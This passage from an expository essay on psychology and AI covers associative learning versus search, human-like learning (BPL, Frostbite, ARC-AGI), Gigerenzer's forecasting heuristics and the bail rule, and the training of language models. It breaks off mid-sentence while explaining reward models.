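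Lind's own evidence concerns planning. In one study he examined, orangutans and bonobos learned to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Later, with the apparatus out of reach, they had to choose between the tool and three useless objects. They could use the chosen object an hour or 14 hours later. In another study, ravens chose a stone that would work an apparatus, or a bottle cap that they could trade with a person for food, often even when they could have a smaller treat immediately. The researchers concluded that the animals planned ahead.

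Lind simulated both studies with a model that keeps two kinds of memory: the value of an action in a situation and the value of the situation itself. It learns the value of the situation by the temporal-difference rule, without discounting.

Suppose the raven handles the stone, then faces the apparatus, then gets food. The apparatus gains value first, and on later trials that value passes back to the stone, as it passes from tone to light in conditioning. The simulated raven comes to prefer the stone to the small treat without planning ahead, because the stone itself has become valuable.

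The simulated animals chose well above chance and reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' lead over the apes. Lind attributes that lead to training, because the ravens had up to 35 practice trials and had learned that the other objects were worthless, while the apes had fewer trials and hadn't learned this. When Lind removed the second kind of memory, the model failed, increasingly taking the small treat. The fit was worst in one ape test, where the apes brought the right tool only 2 times in 16, fewer than the simulation predicted. He concludes only that association can't be ruled out, which is fair, because the original studies kept rewarding correct choices during the tests and so could not separate planning from learning. Lind and Vinken later ran simulations for *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior* (2021) and found that a similar model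 could solve a range of tests from research on animal minds, though one test required an added short-term memory.

### What search adds to association

The paradox depends on game programs winning by association, but the best of them also search. Lind concedes that his models "cannot simulate different outcomes mentally", whereas AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Barto traces this kind of lookahead to Samuel's checkers program and says that it went beyond the simple law of effect. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) credits planning by lookahead with remarkable successes. Its program, MuZero, learned its own model of each game and used it to search.

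DeepMind measured how much search contributed by also rating AlphaGo Zero's network when it chose moves without lookahead. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone had 3,055, a gap that predicts the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Still, 3,055 is close to the rating of the first AlphaGo, which beat the professional Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015. Association took the program to roughly professional level, although the network had learned its associations from the results of searches. Lind's example of video games supports his case better, because the program he cites played them without looking ahead.

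*Reward is not enough* (2022) accepts Lind's comparison between animals and machines but draws the opposite conclusion. A set of matchboxes can learn hexapawn, a game with six pawns. Each box stands for a position and holds coloured beads for the possible moves, and the player removes the bead for a losing move. The paper argues that since nobody calls the matchboxes intelligent, winning at Go by association is no evidence of intelligence either, because AlphaGo differs from them only in quantity. But quantity matters a great deal here, because the matchboxes need a separate box for every position, while a network has to respond sensibly to positions it has never seen.

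Networks manage this in Go because similar positions tend to have similar values. *Impartial Games* (2022) examines games where this is not true, such as Nim, in which players take any number of objects from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last object wins. With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the player to move loses against perfect play. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the player to move can win by taking one object from the largest heap. The rule is short: if the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move loses against perfect play when every column contains an even number of 1s. But a difference of one object can change who wins, so a position's value is hard to judge from similar positions. The paper found that AlphaZero-style training on larger boards failed to generalise to new positions, and that it succeeded on small boards by memorising a few good opening moves.

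A learner's mistakes can therefore reveal more about its method than its wins. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, the philosopher Marta Halina argues that a powerful form of association can explain animals' success on the standard tests of causal reasoning, and that researchers should also study their errors, biases and limits. By that standard, the ten-point drop in the pigeons' accuracy near the boundaries is better evidence of association than their overall score of 68 per cent.

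## Machines meant to learn like people, from 2015

By the time AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, it had learned from at least 100 million games against itself. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) took such gaps as a sign that the programs lacked something people have. They suggested the harder goal of building a program that reaches professional strength at Go after 50,000 games.

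The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman based their proposal on experiments on how people learn, which makes it psychological AI by Gerd Gigerenzer's test. They did not object to engineers ignoring psychology, but they thought engineers could learn from how people learn new concepts, understand scenes and use language, because people were still better than machines at all three.

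The central idea is a contrast between recognising patterns and building models. A program that recognises patterns learns which features go with which answer. A learner with a model of what causes what in the world can also explain an event, imagine a different outcome, and plan for a goal it has never had before.

### What infants already know

Two-month-old infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. By about six months they expect a liquid, but not a solid, to get through a barrier. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke call these early abilities core knowledge. Lake and colleagues focused on two parts of it, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, and took no position on whether infants are born with them or learn them.

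Intuitive physics may work like the software that moves objects in a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, the mind would build a rough model of the tower, including weights and friction, and simulate what happens next. Such simulations closely match adults' predictions, and they can also handle a tower made of ice or a table that somebody bumps. Researchers at Facebook instead trained a neural network, PhysNet, on 100,000 to 200,000 scenes. It equalled people on photographs of real towers and beat them on computer-generated ones, but it could only predict whether towers of two to four cubes would fall.

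Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Suppose A walks towards a box and B blocks the way. A learner could judge B by the rule that whoever blocks someone is unkind. But if the box contains something harmful and A doesn't know, B is protecting A. A learner that represents what A wants and believes can judge both cases, while the rule needs more and more exceptions.

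Lake and colleagues added three ingredients that make learning fast. The first is compositionality, which means building new concepts from familiar parts. The second is causality, which means that the learner's model resembles the process that produced what the learner sees. The third is learning to learn, or meta-learning.

### Learning a letter from one example

Lake, Tenenbaum and the computer scientist Ruslan Salakhutdinov had already combined these three ingredients in 2015, in a program called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). It learns handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection they assembled from the world's alphabets. BPL represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program picks short pen movements from a library, joins them into strokes, and specifies how the strokes connect. Running it twice gives two slightly different drawings, as when a person writes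 the same letter twice.

To learn a new character from a single image, BPL works backwards. It searches for drawing programs that could have produced the image, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(program | image) ∝ P(program) × P(image | program)

The first term on the right is the probability of such strokes, judging by characters in other alphabets. The second is how well the resulting drawing fits the image. Suppose the image is a plus sign. Two long crossing strokes fit it as well as four short strokes that meet in the middle. If the first term is 0.01 for the two-stroke program and 0.0001 for the four-stroke program, the two-stroke program comes out 100 times as likely. BPL recognises another drawing of the same character by calculating how probable that drawing would be if the same program had produced it.

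The test was to match a new drawing to one of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, after seeing each character once. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report, gives the results for BPL and for a simple image-recognition network of the time. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) adds scores for people and for a later network, LCNN. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) gives results for the programs when they first trained on far fewer characters.

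| Learner | Errors after training on 964 characters | Errors after a much smaller training set |
|---|---|---|
| People (no special training) | 4.5% | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple network, 2015 | 13.5% | |
| Prototypical networks, 2017 | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| LCNN, 2018 | 1.1% | |

BPL's advantage was that it needed little training data. With about 150 characters from five alphabets, it still did as well as people, whereas the best networks of 2015 made errors 23 per cent of the time. Lake and colleagues estimated that a person has experience of a few hundred characters at most. BPL could also draw new examples, and judges who compared its drawings with people's could barely tell them apart.

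BPL had less to learn than a person does, however, because its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that people might learn some of this structure, and that a human-like machine should too. People also understand more about characters, for instance that the bar across a 7 is optional.

### Frostbite

Their other test was *Frostbite*, a 1983 Atari game in which the player jumps between drifting ice floes to build an igloo, avoids bears and birds, and must get inside before time runs out. In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that combined Christopher Watkins's Q-learning with a neural network that processed the screen image. It equalled or beat a professional games tester on 29 of 49 Atari games but did poorly on *Frostbite*.

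| Player | Time played | Share of the professional's score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | About 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| DQN that replayed its experience more selectively | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| The same | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same | 231 hours | 46% |
| The same | 924 hours | 83% |

Random play earns about 1.5 per cent, so even the improved program had learned almost nothing after two hours. Ullman and Tenenbaum then each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and tried the game. The professional had averaged 4,335 points. Ullman scored 7,810 after 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20.

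This informal experiment tested two of the paper's authors and compared single games with the average of 30. Ullman's earlier scores, 3,520 and 3,510, were below the professional's. But a more careful experiment would be unlikely to close a gap between minutes and hundreds of hours of play.

A more serious objection is that people bring years of experience to the game, while the DQN had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. The comparison is therefore evidence about the effect of prior knowledge, but it is little help in judging whether people's way of learning is better when both start with the same knowledge.

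People can also switch goals immediately. A competent player can try for the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by a small enough margin not to embarrass them. The DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

### DeepMind's reply

*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was a reply from a DeepMind group that included two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. The group accepted the list of ingredients but wanted programs to learn their own models, with as little as possible built in by hand.

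Their main argument was that physics and psychology are unusual because scientists have studied them long enough for a designer to write down a usable model. Nobody has a comparable model of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing *Frostbite* draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears and video-game lives.

A DeepMind network could draw new versions of a character after seeing it once, but Lake and colleagues objected that it needed extensive training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues replied that BPL relied on prior experience too, because its designers had used their own when they decided to build it from strokes. The network could also learn human faces without any change to its design, which a program made of pen strokes could not do.

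The disagreement was smaller than it looked, since Lake and colleagues had never insisted on building the knowledge in. The two groups disagreed about whether training could produce it. Lake and colleagues thought that evolution had found the brain's structure by trying many designs over millions of years, while training only adjusts the weights of one fixed design and so might never find that structure, however much data it used. DeepMind's group was more hopeful, and cited new networks that could store information quickly without changing their weights.

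### What later programs achieved

Progress in language has supported DeepMind's position. In 2016 Lake and colleagues wrote that machines' abilities in language "lag strikingly" behind people's, and they expected progress to depend on the abilities infants have before they speak. By 2026 language models conversed fluently, though nobody had built intuitive physics or psychology into them. They also accepted new goals in ordinary words, which the DQN couldn't do. Lake moved in this direction too, and the meta-learning network he and Marco Baroni published in 2023 had no built-in rules.

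Programs have done much better on the score part of the *Frostbite* challenge than on the practice-time part. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but only after far more play than the DQN had needed. A year later EfficientZero beat the benchmark on the typical game after only two hours of play, but it scored far below it on *Frostbite*.

Results on the character challenge were similarly split. LCNN made fewer errors than people in 2018, after training on 964 characters. Among programs that did not add altered copies of the images to their training data, BPL held the record until 2021, when the neural network in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* beat both BPL and people. By then, most researchers were using a simpler test, in which the characters come from different alphabets and are easier to tell apart. They also concentrated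 on recognition, although the original challenge included drawing new examples, dividing characters into strokes and inventing new characters in the style of an alphabet.

### Learning like a child

Tenenbaum has not changed his mind about the order in which abilities should develop. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he contrasts AI, which "can start very dumb and become very smart", with people, who start out intelligent about simple things. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues that young children show how much of intelligence lies outside language. Tenenbaum now wants to combine language with probabilistic programs, the kind BPL produces.

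The psychologist Alison Gopnik emphasizes exploration. Children act somewhat like scientists, looking for evidence that will decide between explanations and trying one thing at a time. In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues showed children and adults a toy machine that lit up when the right blocks were on it. Sometimes a single block was enough, and sometimes only a pair would work. Preschool children accepted the unusual rule about pairs more readily than adults, who tended to assume that one block turned the machine on.

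Gopnik's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) uses three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup story, strangers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. Gopnik has used the tale elsewhere to describe language models, whose abilities come from what millions of people have written. A child who explores can find out things that nobody has written down.

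There is some evidence that exploration also helps machines. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers*, reports that a virtual robot at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology learned language twice as fast after researchers made it curious. The robot also went on playful detours and made grammatical slips like a toddler's. The result comes from a simulated robot and may not carry over to language models.

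Children learn to speak from far less language than models train on. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, draws on interviews in *MIT Technology Review* rather than on a single experiment. In it, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank says that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, and that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". Companies train current models on hundreds of billions of pieces of text, thousands of times what a toddler hears. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its failure is a poor guide to what newer methods could learn from the same words.

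Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, measured what children hear. They installed cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over a child's first 1,000 days. They have analysed eight of the children, who each heard between 6 and 27 million words during the recordings. Parents reported every month which words their child knew. The age at which children had learned half the words on a standard list ranged from 12 to 22 months.

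Raviv and colleagues then trained a separate copy of one neural network on each child's recordings. Each copy started with random weights and no prior training on English. One part learned to divide speech into units 20 milliseconds long, and another learned to predict the next unit. When the network could reliably predict a sequence, it added that sequence to its dictionary. It processed each day's speech in the original order, and at the end of the day it replayed some speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be chosen. The replay imitates how people are thought to consolidate memories during sleep. Without enough of it, the network could not match the children's progress.

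The networks learned thousands of words, and their vocabularies grew at about the same pace as the children's. This is good evidence that the speech in an ordinary home contains enough regularity for a learner to find words in it, but weaker evidence about how children find them. The researchers used three settings, including the amount of replay, to account for differences between children, and they replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech made from transcripts. The networks also learned only which sounds go together, while the parents reported which words their children understood or said.

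Understanding requires a link between words and things. The Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* describes an experiment in which Lake and colleagues trained a network on video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore from six months to two years of age. The network learned to connect many words with what the child saw, so some of this link, too, can be learned without built-in knowledge of objects.

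Caroline Rowland, a psychologist quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, concludes that engineers who want machines to learn language as well as people may have to redesign them "from the ground up". Her argument is sound if the aim is to learn from as little data as a child does, but less persuasive if the aim is a machine that uses language well, because the existing design has produced one by using more data.

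### AlexNot

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet designed a test of the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem from a few examples, which Lake and colleagues had found missing. Each task in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, consists of two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks share a rule, but all the rules use core knowledge, such as movement, counting, and telling same from different. Most people can solve most of the tasks, and a typical attempt takes 2.3 minutes. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

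In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger attempt ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, is based on the three principles in the title and on global workspace theory, a psychological theory that specialised mental processes share information through a common space. The second and third principles resemble Herbert Simon's views on problem solving and intuition.

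AlexNot looks for the program that gives the shortest complete description of the examples. Suppose three pairs each show a 10 × 10 grid and its mirror image. Writing out the three answers square by square takes 300 entries. The rule "copy the grid" is short, but it might leave 120 squares to correct. "Mirror the grid" is about as short and leaves none, so AlexNot chooses it. AlexNot finds such rules with an evolutionary search that keeps and varies the better programs, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge.

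| Solver | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks used | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |
| MindsAI, third in the 2025 contest | 12.6% | Private | $0.20 |
| The ARChitects, second | 16.5% | Private | $0.20 |
| NVARC, first | 24.0% | Private | $0.20 |

The contest figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the competition. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on a par with the top three, at less than one five-thousandth of the cost. But the scores are not strictly comparable, because anyone can study the public tasks while building a solver, and the organisers keep the private ones secret.

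A combination of AlexNot and NVARC is better evidence for the symbolic approach. It scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, while NVARC alone scored 24.0 per cent in the 2025 final. The two scores may come from different tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but AlexNot probably solved some problems that the neural network missed.

Large commercial models score far higher than all these programs. Google reported 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for its Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, at a cost of dollars per task. The contest limits the computing power that each entry can use, so such models could not compete in it. Case and Danger do not want AI to go back to purely symbolic programs, and they offer AlexNot as a proof of concept. It is much less accurate than the leading models, but it solves one task in eight for a few thousandths of a cent, which suggests that built-in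 core knowledge can replace a great deal of computation.

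## Human rules of thumb as forecasting algorithms, 2020–2026

AlexNot gives up accuracy to be simple, but Gigerenzer argues that a simple program can be more accurate than a complex one on some problems if its designers base its rule on how people think. He calls such rules heuristics, meaning rules that deliberately ignore part of the available information.

Under his stable-world principle, complex algorithms do best where the rules are fixed and data are plentiful, as in chess, so Deep Blue could win without imitating masters. Human intelligence evolved to cope with a world that changes in unexpected ways, so heuristics taken from people should do best when the future may not resemble the past.

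The principle relies on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, a person knows every possible event, its consequences and its probability, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, some of the possibilities are unknown, so nobody can assign meaningful probabilities that add up to 1. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice covers only cases where people can list every possibility, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to planning a picnic.

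Suppose a parent has to choose whether a child should swim in the river or climb trees. Among several hundred local children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen out of trees. Yesterday a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. Even with this case added, the river has had only 2 accidents to the trees' 12. But the crocodile is probably still there, so a sensible parent ignores the record and chooses the trees.

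### Predicting the flu from last week's figure

In 2008, Google's engineers built Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. They chose 45 of 50 million search queries and trained the program on data from 2003 to 2007. The program learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer, so when swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009, its estimates were too low for months. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than half. After two more updates, Google closed the service in 2015.

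In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2022) tested Google Flu Trends against the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. They based the rule on the "law of recency" of the early nineteenth-century philosopher Thomas Brown, who held that recent experiences come to mind more easily than old ones. If last week's share was 3 per cent, the forecast for this week is 3 per cent. If the true figure is 3.3 per cent, the forecast is off by 0.3 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the true figure.

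That was also the heuristic's average error from March 2007 to August 2015, compared with 20 per cent for Google Flu Trends. The heuristic did better in every year and against every version of Google's program.

### Reporting delays

The fairness of the comparison depends on what data each method had at the time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts a week from Sunday to Saturday and publishes its figure the following Friday, so the heuristic's forecast for the current week is ready on Friday. Google updated its estimate daily and finalized it on Saturday. Katsikopoulos and colleagues used that final estimate, so the heuristic had no timing advantage. Before Friday, though, anyone using the heuristic would have had to rely on the figure for the week before last.

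Revisions to the CDC's figures are a more serious problem. Some clinics report late, so the CDC keeps correcting a week's figure for at least two or three weeks. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, pointed out that most earlier studies had used the final figures, which nobody had when the forecasts were due. The heuristic's 9 per cent error was also calculated from final figures. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the figures the CDC first published, for the weeks where these were available, the heuristic's error rose to 13 per cent while Google's stayed at 20 per cent, cutting the heuristic's lead from 11 points to 7. They reported this in a footnote, and Gigerenzer's 2023 article gives only the 9 per cent.

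Kandula and Shaman also objected to the contest itself, because Google's engineers had meant the program to supplement the CDC's reports, not replace them. They built a statistical model that corrected Google's latest estimate using recent figures from Google and the CDC. In the winter of 2012–13, when Google's estimates were at their worst, the correction cut the average squared error from 5.75 to 0.62. They then forecast flu up to four weeks ahead, with and without the corrected estimate.

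| Weeks ahead | Squared error, CDC reports only | Squared error, with corrected Google estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 1.199 | 0.968 |

An earlier study, *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, had also found that using Google's estimates alongside past flu levels reduced the error, by 16 to 53 per cent. Searches therefore contained information that the CDC's past figures lacked. Google's original program went wrong because it estimated flu from searches alone, so it could repeat an error for months while the CDC published figures that would have corrected it. Gigerenzer accepts that a program can combine both sources, but thinks this makes it harder to understand.

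The recency heuristic's advantage also shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. *Towards the Use of Neural Networks for Influenza Prediction* (2019) reports that a neural network beat the best existing methods at forecasting flu in US states and cities more than two weeks ahead. According to Gigerenzer, no model in the study beat the recency heuristic one or two weeks ahead, but the network was best at three to four weeks.

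### Simplicity or adaptability

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published four commentaries on the flu study. In the most probing, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the Oxford econometrician Jennifer Castle (2021) recognised the heuristic as the random-walk forecast, which econometricians already used, and explained when it works.

A numerical example illustrates her explanation. Suppose flu-related visits are steady at 2 per cent, and chance moves each week's figure up or down by a typical 0.3 points. A forecaster who knows the long-run level predicts 2 every week, with an average squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. The heuristic repeats last week's figure, which contains its own chance deviation, so its average squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Now suppose the level jumps to 3 per cent. If the forecaster doesn't notice and keeps predicting 2, the average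 squared error rises to 1² + 0.09 = 1.09. The heuristic makes one large error in the week of the jump, and then its average squared error returns to 0.18.

This example illustrates the stable-world principle, with a limit that Gigerenzer doesn't state. If the jump is smaller than the usual chance deviation, which is 0.3 points here, ignoring it still gives better forecasts than the heuristic.

Castle concluded that the heuristic wins because it adapts, not because it is simple. Always predicting the same number is even simpler but usually useless, and designers can also build complex models that adjust to sudden changes. The heuristic cannot forecast an epidemic growing exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast, last week's figure, is always half the true one.

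Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, complained that Katsikopoulos and colleagues had tested only one series of data. This was a little harsh, since the heuristic also had the smaller error in most weeks in all ten US regions, though this was still one disease in one country. They had better grounds for two other complaints. The heuristic gives a single number with no indication of how wrong it might be, and its inventors had dismissed models that simulate how an infection spreads without testing it against them. The epidemic modeller Robert Moss (*Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*) added that a week's notice is too short to prepare for an outbreak. A government deciding whether to make masks compulsory also needs two forecasts, one with masks and one without, which the heuristic can't supply.

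In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues offered a second rule, which predicts that the latest change will repeat itself:

forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before)

With a = 1 this is their new trend-recency heuristic, and with a = 0 it is the old one. If the share rises from 2 per cent to 4, the old heuristic predicts 4 and the new one predicts 6. If the share is doubling, the true figure is 8, so the new heuristic is closer but still too low. The choice of a made little difference on the flu data, where the average error was between 8.7 and 10.4 per cent for every value from 0 to 1. They agreed that forecasts should indicate their uncertainty but left this to future research.

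### The bail rule

Gigerenzer's other main example concerns courts. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home to wait for trial or must post bail, which often means jail for those who can't pay. The judge has to guess whether the defendant will come back to court. Jung and colleagues (2020), whose work Gigerenzer describes, built simple rules for such decisions in three steps:

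1. Select a few features by adding one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the prediction.
2. Fit a standard statistical model, a logistic regression, that gives each selected feature a weight.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is, say, 3, and round each to a whole number.

For example, rescaling would turn fitted weights of 0.90, 0.64 and 0.27 into 3, 2.13 and 0.9, and rounding would then give 3, 2 and 1.

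Jung and colleagues applied the method to 165,000 cases of non-violent offences, with 64 features for each defendant. The method kept only age and the number of court dates the defendant had missed. Under the resulting rule, a defendant gets 3 points for being 18 to 20, 2 for being 21 to 30 and 1 for being 31 to 50. One missed date adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The judge releases anyone who scores below 3.5.

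| Age | No missed dates | One missed date | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3, release | 5, bail | 6, bail |
| 21–30 | 2, release | 4, bail | 5, bail |
| 31–50 | 1, release | 3, release | 4, bail |
| 51 and over | 0, release | 2, release | 3, release |

A 25-year-old who has never missed a court date scores 2 and goes free. With one missed date, the same person scores 4 and has to post bail. The table also makes it easy to spot the odd result that a defendant over 50 goes free no matter how many dates they have missed. Someone also has to choose the threshold, because a higher one frees more people but leads to more missed dates.

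According to Gigerenzer, the rule predicted as well as machine-learning models that used all 64 features, and it outperformed judges. On 21 other datasets, rules with five features and whole-number weights did as well as regressions that used every feature. The comparison with judges is less certain than the one with other models, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

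Gigerenzer traces the rounding to research on memory. In one experiment, people who read that 30,000 transfer students had received offers from the University of California later gave numbers closer to the true figure, 28,752, than those who had read the exact number. This is a good reason to give judges a rule with round numbers, which they can remember and add up in their heads. The memory research doesn't explain why the rule predicts well, because a computer can store the exact weights.

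### Equal weights

The better explanation comes from work in the 1970s, before the memory experiment. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, and then Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, studied models that give every factor the same weight. Such a model counts each factor as +1 if it favors an outcome and −1 if it goes against it, then adds up the results. Gigerenzer cites a test on 20 forecasting tasks in which these equal weights predicted new cases better, on average, than weights estimated by regression.

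A regression's weights are those that best fit the sample used to estimate them, including its chance patterns, so a different sample would have given different weights. Forecasters call the resulting error variance. Equal weights have none because they are not estimated from data. They have more bias, meaning that they are wrong in the same direction every time, but when data are scarce or the new cases come from a different source, the lower variance can more than offset the added bias. With ample data from a stable source, the regression should forecast better.

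Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit a famous rule of this kind, by the historian Allan Lichtman, with forecasting Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when polls favoured Hillary Clinton. The rule counts how many of 13 statements about the party in power are true. In 2024 Lichtman used it to forecast a victory for Kamala Harris, who lost.

### What the human origin contributes

The recency heuristic meets Gigerenzer's test for psychological AI, since its designers say they took it from a theory of memory. But most of the evidence suggests that its human origin is not why it works. Forecasters had long used last week's value as a baseline without drawing on psychology. With the CDC's first figures, an ordinary regression on last week's value had an error of 12 per cent, against the heuristic's 13. Gigerenzer also cites a study of flu forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic in which the most accurate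 method was exponential smoothing, a standard statistical tool that averages past weeks and gives recent ones more weight. Like the heuristic, it adapts quickly.

People themselves don't apply simple rules especially well. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* cites a review of 136 studies in medicine and psychiatry that compared experts with algorithms, most of them simple. The algorithms did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the rest were ties. One reason is that people are inconsistent. Nine radiologists who judged the same stomach ulcers twice contradicted themselves about 20 per cent of the time. A model of an expert's decisions often does better than the expert because it applies the expert's policy every time.

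Experts seem to know which information to look at. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months was gone for good. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23 per cent of the airline's customers and 17 per cent of the clothing firm's, while a statistical model of buying behaviour misclassified 27 and 25 per cent. The two were equally accurate at an online CD shop. The managers had picked out one useful fact, the time since the last purchase, and a sensible cut-off.

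Gigerenzer's group used expert knowledge in a similar way with the Bank of England. Their rule for spotting vulnerable banks is a sequence of up to three questions, and the first bad answer raises a red flag. The first question is whether a bank's capital is less than 4.1 per cent of its total assets. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*, such rules can perform comparably to regressions that need more information. In the bail rule, by contrast, a statistical procedure chose the two features, and psychology contributed at most the rounding.

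### The forecasting contests of 2026

The stable-world principle also has a bolder implication, that people should keep an advantage over complex algorithms when the world is uncertain. In 2023, Gigerenzer supported this by citing big data's failure to predict the 2008 financial crisis and Trump's 2016 victory. Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events, now offers a better test, because nobody can list everything that might affect a war or an election.

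In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A single result could be luck, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, and about 20 points a year before that.

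These results contradict the view that uncertainty gives people a lasting advantage over complex algorithms. The contests didn't test the narrower claim that simple rules can beat complex ones, because they compared AI systems with people and not with rules such as "nothing will change". The results also provide little evidence about predicting whether an individual defendant will come to court, a task on which a model with 64 features has failed to beat one with two.

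Castle's distinction between methods that adapt quickly and those that adapt slowly explains the change better than Gigerenzer's distinction between simple and complex methods. Google Flu Trends was complex and slow to adapt, since its engineers updated it only three times. A system built on a language model is far more complex, but it can read the morning's news before it gives a probability, so it too can take account of unexpected events.

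## Language models and the dispute over imitation, 2020–2026

Current language models have usually learned in three stages. They first learn to predict text that people have written, then learn from people's ratings of their answers, and later practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Each stage resembles a form of conditioning, but the designers of each stage took very different amounts from psychology.

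### Predicting text

A language model splits text into words and parts of words. At each point it gives every possible continuation a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. Suppose a model has read "salt and" and considers only three continuations. If the text goes on with "vinegar", training makes the model give "vinegar" a higher probability.

| Next word | Probability before | Target | Error | Probability after |
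|---|---|---|---|---|
| pepper | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.46 |
| vinegar | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| sand | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The error is the target minus the output, as in the delta rule. The last column gives the probabilities recalculated from the scores, assuming that training moves each word's score by half its error. In a real model, backpropagation uses the errors to adjust billions of weights. Classical conditioning is the closest parallel in psychology, because the next word arrives whatever the model does. Psychology contributed to the method only slightly and indirectly, through Jeffrey Elman's word-predicting network, whose design the transformer replaced.

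At this stage, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of about 8 million web pages, and nobody marked the right answers in it. The right answer at each point is the next word, so researchers call the method self-supervised learning. The amount of data therefore depends on how much people have written, not on how many labellers a company can pay. Popular accounts often say, wrongly, that people label the data for this stage. Crair, for instance, writes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from data sets that people had labelled.

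### Learning from ratings

Companies use answers written by people to turn text predictors into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and then rank answers the model had produced. Raters preferred the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

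Nobody can rate the millions of answers a model gives in practice, so designers train another network, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

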